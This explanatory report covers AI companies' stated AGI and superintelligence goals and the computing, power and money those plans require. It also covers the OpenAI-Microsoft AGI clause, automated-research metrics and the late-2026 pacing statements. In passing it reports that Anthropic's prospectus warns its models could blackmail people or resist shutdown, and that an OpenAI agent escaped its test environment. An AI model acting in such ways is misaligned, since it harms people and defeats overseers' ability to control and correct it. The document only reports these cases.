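# AI companies' stated AGI goals and the computing, energy and capital they require

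## The terms and units needed to read an AI company's plan

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. Several companies say they are trying to build one or the other, and that this requires hundreds of billions of dollars and data centers that draw as much power as cities. Critics say people who live near the data centers bear part of the cost. The companies' plans mix terms from computer science, power engineering and accounting, so a reporter, county official, investor or resident who has to judge one can easily mistake one unit for another.

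### AGI and superintelligence

Neither name has an agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These definitions measure different things, so a system could pass every test that psychologists give to adults and still replace few employees. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

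Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used six families of definition to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the family that measures task performance, failed under three others, and was undecided under the economic family for lack of evidence about replaced labor. The last family rules out yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves little weight. But the same dispute came up in September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, replied in Scientific American that AGI had arrived several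 years earlier by some older definitions, and that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

Superintelligence has no firmer definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines it as a system more capable than large organizations of people, a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual. Musser found that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump announced that the US government would start calling all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, so a federal document that uses the phrase may be about an ordinary chatbot.

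Investors also encounter these words. The Motley Fool, an investment publisher, counted 29 companies that had used AGI language in US securities filings since 2023, according to WHIO's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026). If a document uses either word without defining it, the word expresses an ambition, but readers can't tell whether the company has achieved it.

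### Who does what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. In late 2026, the companies usually listed are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, SpaceX's AI division (Grok; formerly the separate company xAI), Microsoft, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Most of these companies depend on others for some of their physical infrastructure. Cloud firms such as Oracle and Amazon own computers and rent them out. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors. In China, Huawei makes its own, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs them. Landlords construct the buildings, and utilities deliver the electricity.

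Nearly every role at one data center site in Saline Township, Michigan, belongs to a different company. The site is part of Stargate, a joint project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, lists these roles. OpenAI will use the computing, and Oracle will own the hardware, which will probably carry Nvidia chips. Related Digital is developing the campus, and the utility DTE Energy will supply the power. A resident's question about noise and an investor's question about debt would therefore go to different companies, and not necessarily to OpenAI, even if the headline names it.

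Some companies hold several roles at once. Google trains models, designs its own chips and owns data centers. Microsoft trains models and rents computing to other developers. Knowing who owns a data center is therefore not enough to tell who is using it. Epoch AI's researchers say that once a data center is running, they often do not know for sure whose work its machines are doing.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

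An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, by running examples through the program and correcting the numbers a little each time. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model. Both are measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. "Compute" is the industry's word for this work, or for the capacity to do it.

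Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, matching that would take about 400 million years. A single chatbot response takes something like 10^14 FLOP, so one training run equals about a trillion responses. Inference still matters at that ratio, because ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand responses for each of them would use as much compute as the training run. Ostrovsky also cites a finding that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run.

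AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on frontier AI, uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because a company can meet the definition while well behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from 2025, took about five times as many operations as the law's threshold. From 2027, a state agency must reconsider each year whether the definition still fits.

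FLOP measures an amount of computing work, while the nearly identical FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. Writers often confuse the two. If 100,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, together they run at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a job of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company can shorten that time by buying more or faster chips, but the job still requires 10^26 FLOP.

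### What a data center contains

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's are tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line named Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip rated by its maker at twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

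Operators stack accelerators in racks, steel cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. All of that electricity becomes heat, more than fans can remove. So a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, and cooling equipment outside the building releases the heat into the air. Some designs evaporate water, which draws on the local supply, and others blow air over refrigerated coils. The site also needs a grid connection or its own power plants, as well as backup generators, usually diesel. Plans for one site that serves Anthropic include 238 backup generators.

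In a headline, "a data center" may mean a single hall or a campus of ten buildings. Epoch AI uses the term for any group of buildings that run specialized AI hardware, share a hardware owner or an operator, and are close together (within 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb).

### Power and energy

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A watt measures how fast a machine uses electricity at a given moment; a watt-hour is what one watt adds up to over an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and the industry quotes the size of its data centers in gigawatts. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses

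1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Real sites use less than this because machines sit idle and need maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A gigawatt figure can also refer to either IT power, which supplies only the computing equipment, or facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead and is 20 to 50 percent higher. "A 1 GW data center" could therefore accurately describe a site that uses anything from 5.3 TWh a year (1 GW of facility power at 60 percent) to 10.5 TWh (1 GW of IT power with the largest overhead, at 80 percent), a twofold range.

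Comparisons with cities and homes have the same problem. Epoch AI calculates that Seattle uses about 1 GW on average over the year, while Ostrovsky puts the city's peak demand at about 1.7 GW. Both figures are fair, but a data center's capacity looks larger against the average than against the peak, so writers can choose whichever suits their argument. By Ostrovsky's figure, an American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average, so 1 GW drawn continuously matches the use of some 830,000 households. A 1 GW data center running at 60 to 80 percent of capacity matches between 500,000 and 660,000.

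The small amount of energy used by one chatbot response doesn't refute concern about AI's total power demand, though people quote it as if it did. Ostrovsky estimates that one response uses 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds, and also finds that AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. The figures are compatible because the second covers all use of AI, including training.

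The gigawatts in a company's plan may not exist yet. Contracted capacity is capacity that someone has signed for, whether or not it has been built, while operating capacity has power and is running. Handover, when a builder gives the finished building to its tenant, comes between the two. Press releases often present this stage as completion, though the tenant may still have to install and start the machines.

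### Capital expenditure, operating cost and compute commitments

The money in these plans falls into three categories, which an imaginary 1 GW data center can illustrate. The amounts used here are invented but plausible. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates construction and equipment costs of $32 billion for Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas.

Suppose a landlord spends $10 billion on land, buildings, cooling and electrical gear, and a cloud firm spends $25 billion on accelerators and other hardware to go inside. That $35 billion is capital expenditure, money spent on things that last for years. Operating cost is the money spent running the site. If the site draws 70 percent of its capacity on average, it uses 6.1 TWh a year, which costs about $370 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Staff, repairs and insurance bring the operating cost to roughly $1 billion a year. If a frontier developer signs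 a contract to rent all the computing for five years at $10 billion a year, its compute commitment is $50 billion.

Adding the $50 billion to the $35 billion to get an $85 billion project would count much of the same spending twice, because the cloud firm expects to use the developer's rent to recover the cost of the hardware and pay the landlord. The developer has no capital expenditure here, and in the first year it owes $10 billion, a fifth of the headline commitment. Two companies' spending figures are directly comparable only if they fall under the same heading and cover the same number of years.

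### From a goal to the neighbors

A goal such as AGI requires compute, compute requires power, and both cost money. Data centers also affect the people around them. Some are ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's electricity rates, and they may end up paying for new lines and plants. In some regions, part of their bill comes from a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Others live downwind of on-site generation, power plants that serve the data center directly. Regulators can respond with a large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms for very large customers, and local governments can impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers.

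A company can be convincing on one link and vague on the next, so each link needs its own document.

| Question | Document | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What is the company trying to build? | Charter or mission statement | A definition, and who decides that the company has met it |
| How much computing has it secured, and for how long? | Contract, or a summary of it in a securities filing | Capacity, start date, length, and the terms on which either side can leave |
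| What has it spent, and what does it owe? | Securities filing | Capital expenditure for the period; commitments listed by year |
| What may the builder put on the site? | Building and air permits | Number of buildings, turbines and generators; emission limits |
| How much electricity will the site take, and who pays for the connection? | Utility filing with the state regulator | Megawatts by year, minimum payments, who bears the cost if the customer leaves |

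The documents differ in how binding they are. A company risks almost nothing by publishing a charter, while a false statement in a securities filing exposes it to penalties. A permit allows construction but does not require it. Contracts are the most binding, but their full text is seldom public. When two documents give different sizes for the same site, the most likely reason is a difference in what was counted. The developer of a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW, which is IT power, while Epoch AI lists about 2 GW because it adds cooling.

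## What the companies say they are building, and how anyone would know it was built

The companies that train frontier AI have all named a goal, but few have written down what would count as reaching it. A county official who hears that superintelligence requires a new data center should ask how the company defines superintelligence, when it expects to build it, and who will decide whether it has succeeded, which in most cases is the company itself.

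### The stated goals

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, checked an archived copy and found that the definition has not changed since at least March 2019. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and OpenAI does not state whether plumbing and nursing count, though a system without a body can do neither. Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, used a looser wording in *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post about a new legal structure for raising capital. They replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems", which can include machines that are not autonomous.

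In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. The promise would typically take effect when the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI itself would judge the odds and whether the rival was safety-conscious, and would settle the terms case by case, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken the promise. The charter contains no date for AGI. OpenAI has since set a nearer target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and restated it in September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*.

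Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote employee would and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. Unusually, his definition also includes a hardware requirement, that the computers used to train the system must be able to run millions of copies of it.

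Anthropic restated its goals for investors in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. CBS News put the filing's broadest ambition in its headline, *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026). The business plan is narrower. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that two Anthropic authors described the company as heading toward RSI. They wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase.

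Google DeepMind has come closest to a scale for measuring AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) ranked systems by the share of skilled adults they match: half for "competent", 90 percent for "expert", 99 percent for "virtuoso", and everyone for "superhuman". They placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at a lower level, "emerging", which covers systems about as good as an unskilled person. They thought that "competent" performance across a wide range of tasks came nearest to what many people had meant by AGI. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar for AGI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They planned for systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and considered it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030.

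The remaining companies have published goals without tests for whether they have met them. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. In an April 2024 interview, he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and in any case within two years. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman leads a team pursuing "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. That phrase describes whom the system would serve but sets no threshold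 for how capable it must be.

DeepSeek's slogan is about unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that AGI might take two, five or ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and only a starting point. He described three stages, ending with AI that improves itself and surpasses people.

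| Company | Stated goal | Definition or test | Date given | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | None for AGI; automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Charter (2018); September 2026 report |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI"; AI that improves AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | Amodei's essay (2024); S-1 (2026) |
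| Google DeepMind | AGI | Percentile of skilled adults matched | Plausible by 2030, for the 99th percentile | Research papers (2023, 2025) |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | None | None; this decade "decisive" | Zuckerberg's letter (2025) |
| SpaceX's AI division | Understand the universe | None | Within two years of April 2024, for AI smarter than any person | Mission statement (2023); Musk interview (2024) |
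| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Serves people and humanity | None | Announcement (2025) |
| DeepSeek | AGI | None | Two, five or ten years from 2024 | Slogan; Liang interview (2024) |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Three stages, ending in self-improvement | None | Wu's speech (2025) |

Even Google DeepMind's scale lacks an agreed set of tasks for comparing a system with skilled adults. Most of the dates come from essays and interviews, where a wrong prediction has few consequences. Musk's deadline has passed, and people can still argue about whether his prediction came true because it included no test for "smarter". The most useful date in the table is OpenAI's March 2028, because it applies to a system that is described and appears in the company's own report.

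### When a company's documents disagree

Anthropic's October S-1 prospectus and a later essay differ on which steps to slow development the company would take alone. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but that other steps had to involve the whole industry. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Which document an investor should rely on depends on what happens to the company if it departs from each one.

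Buyers of the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The US rule that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover an initial public offering, so lawyers fill the document with warnings. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on the filing, including one on its warnings that Anthropic's models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks". Such a warning protects the company if the event occurs but gives no estimate of how likely it is. The risk of being sued also makes the filing's sentences about RSI informative, because it gives the company good reason to tell buyers what its business depends on.

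An essay by the chief executive is weaker evidence of what the company will do. Shareholders could sue for fraud if it misstated facts, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness, and changing a plan doesn't by itself show either. The essay can still be the better source for events after the filing. The November essay reported that a delay had already begun, which the October prospectus could not have established. An investor should take the business plan from the S-1 and the delay from the essay, then check the next quarterly report to see whether the delay continued.

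OpenAI's charter is useful mainly as a record of what the company once thought AGI meant. Only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can rewrite it whenever both agree. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, but only shareholders can sue over how they do so. Those who could change the goal are the seven co-founders, who keep 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes according to the reports Tsai collected, and a separate trust, which appoints most of the board.

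Press summaries also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) now did the troubleshooting. OpenAI itself said that several teams had seen attendance fall and one had stopped holding office hours. The difference is small, but Fortune's version makes the automation look more complete than OpenAI claimed.

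### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Microsoft would have no commercial right to AGI itself, and OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when AGI had been achieved. This gave the partners opposite interests, because an early declaration would free OpenAI from its largest backer, while Microsoft gained from every year without one.

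The charter's definition was too loose for that purpose. In December 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported a stricter test, quoted by Willison, from documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

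Accountants can apply a profit test, but profit may not reflect intelligence. A company whose ordinary chatbots could earn investors $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without building anything its own charter would call AGI. Another company might automate most office work, then lose its margins in a price war and never pass the test. The word "able" also brought back some of the vagueness, since somebody had to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it.

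In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would use. Verification would also affect fewer of Microsoft's rights, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever was earlier, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would also stop on verification. The new terms let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, and the next month it announced Suleyman's superintelligence team.

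On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it remained the same. On April 27, they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from those words that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* came to the same conclusion.

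This history does not show whether AGI was near or far in April 2026. The Decoder, citing The Information, traced the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Under the 2025 terms, the panel would have reviewed any formal declaration of AGI, and its decision could have affected Microsoft's revenue. By September, when OpenAI made its statement about AGI and Astra, nothing in the contract depended on it.

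The $100 billion profit figure that people still cite as OpenAI's definition of AGI was a reported term in one contract, which the companies later replaced. The definition in OpenAI's charter did not change during that time.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

Outsiders can check OpenAI's research targets more closely than they can check AGI. In the fall of 2025, the company set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026, it declared the goal met. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the charter, this definition specifies a kind of task, its length and a role for people. But it doesn't set a required success rate, so a system that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds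 one time in three could both qualify.

Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, fairly objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Much of the September evidence also concerned use rather than results. For instance, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. This shows that researchers find agents worth running, but not how often the agents succeed.

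A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gave more direct figures on November 18, which EconoTimes summarizes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. They were 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

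The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand to an agent, so it does not mean that AI does half of OpenAI's research. The kinds of tasks they chose may also have changed between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison does not isolate improvement in the models. In the September report, another AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

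The two time bands also stop short of the "few days" in the intern's definition. Moving from the shorter band to the longer one doubles the length of the task and cuts the success rate by about a quarter (35 ÷ 46 = 0.76). If two further doublings did the same, agents would complete tasks of 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days, about 20 percent of the time without help:

0.35 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.20.

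Two data points are a weak basis for a curve. A 20 percent unaided success rate would not refute OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But these figures do not support the idea of an AI intern that finishes a three-day assignment alone most of the time.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar mixture, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They criticized the agents' judgment about research and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

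Other measures of the same trend are not interchangeable with these. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In an outside check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update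 of November 20, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming more difficult to measure, so outside testing may also get harder.

OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). An investor who wants to hold the company to this should ask it now to specify the length of the tasks, the success rate that counts as a pass, and an outside grader. Agreeing on these in 2026 would be more useful than getting a definition on the day of the announcement.

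Such forecasts can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By the end of November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Whether AGI is a useful goal

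Some researchers object to the goal itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things and makes political choices look technical, and that pursuing generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. It recommends that researchers choose several specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. The AGI clause supports the point about consensus, since two companies made a contract depend on the term and then kept changing how to decide whether it applied.

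Researchers have tried to fix this vagueness with better definitions. Morris and colleagues offered their levels, and Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed a numerical score. So far there are more definitions but no agreement on one. Still, a company that adopted any of them in advance would at least give outsiders something to test.

Another reply is that a general system may succeed at things nobody thought to list as specific goals, and that developers aiming at generality have produced striking work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which makes checking them easier. These results count against the idea that a vague goal must lead to poor science.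 They do not show that the word AGI was necessary, since a company that only wanted a very good mathematical assistant might have built the same model.

The objection is stronger when a company uses AGI to justify a particular data center, because the company can defer AGI, or announce it, by choosing another definition, whereas a missed target for an automated researcher would be visible in March 2028.

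### The November 2026 statements on limits and pace

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly qualified their goals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that the two men differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

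Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces (words or parts of words), where the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Measuring perplexity takes little computation and no human graders. Companies' results are comparable only if they use the same test text and divide it into pieces in the same way, and a model trained on the test text will have a lower perplexity than it should. No value of perplexity is known to mark the point where AI exceeds people or the point where people lose control of it.

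The proposal is far from a rule. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what happens if a company ignores it. The post also does not commit OpenAI to stop at any stated point. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little far, because OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment.

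Amodei's essay, published the same day, contains more numbers and fewer principles that depend on rivals. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He now reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

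Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow RSI, which the company had described to investors as central to its business. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer badly inadequate. If RSI needs six more generations of Claude to finish, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, waits of 14 days would add 84 days in all, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

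Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei disagree most about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI, and neither can cite a measurement that settles the question.

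Slower AI development might not leave data centers idle, judging by OpenAI's own data. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on Astra, and over the next week the computing assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Teams gave other models more computing, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that computing freed by new controls will naturally go to other research.

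## Why the companies say this needs so much computing

AI models have become more capable as developers have trained them with more compute, and the gains have followed formulas accurate enough to plan around. The companies base their case mainly on this pattern. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). That sentence is about developing and deploying frontier models and does not mention AGI. A company could need ever more compute to stay ahead of its rivals and serve its customers whether or not AGI is within reach, so a given data center may be meant for those purposes rather than for AGI.

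### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the model's average error, and it equals the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure Altman and Brockman suggested for limiting AI. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the lowest possible error, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. A larger model reduces only the second term and more data reduces only the third, so a developer has to increase both.

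The compute bill follows from a second rule:

C = 6ND.

For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Developers use such fits to reduce the risk of an expensive run. Ted Moskovitz, who heads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described its job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

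### A worked training run

Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens. It needs

C = 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The job takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, on 100,000 accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Renting the chips would cost $125 million to $250 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour, the range Epoch AI uses for recent years.

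The leading companies have much more computing than this training run would need. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 GW. The chips in the example are roughly H100s, so the run would occupy about 0.11 GW of that fleet for five weeks. If all of OpenAI's chips could have worked on it together, they would have finished in about two days. One training run of this size cannot justify a gigawatt site. Companies would need larger runs, the research around them, or customer demand to justify one.

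### Why each improvement costs more than the last

Suppose a developer always chooses the best balance of model size and data. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 (a = 0.34, b = 0.28), the part of the error above the floor then shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154. Three equal reductions have very different prices:

| Error above the floor | Compute required |
|---|---|
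| From 0.4 to 0.3 | 6.5 times as much |
| From 0.3 to 0.2 | 14 times as much again |
| From 0.2 to 0.1 | 91 times as much again |

The exact multiples depend on the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports errors in the 2022 estimates. With its corrected constants, the last step takes about 49 times as much compute, but the pattern is the same.

With the 2022 constants, the model in the worked example has an error of 1.80. Doubling both its parameters and its data quadruples the compute, so training takes 139 days on the same chips. The error falls to 1.78, which lowers perplexity from 6.06 to 5.93. Even this small change could matter, because most text is easy to predict and a small fall in the average error can come from the few hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation. The formula can't show whether that happened, because it predicts only the error on text. Nobody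 has a formula that relates this error to the ability to do a job, so no company can use the scaling law to calculate how many data centers AGI requires.

### What has changed since the early scaling laws

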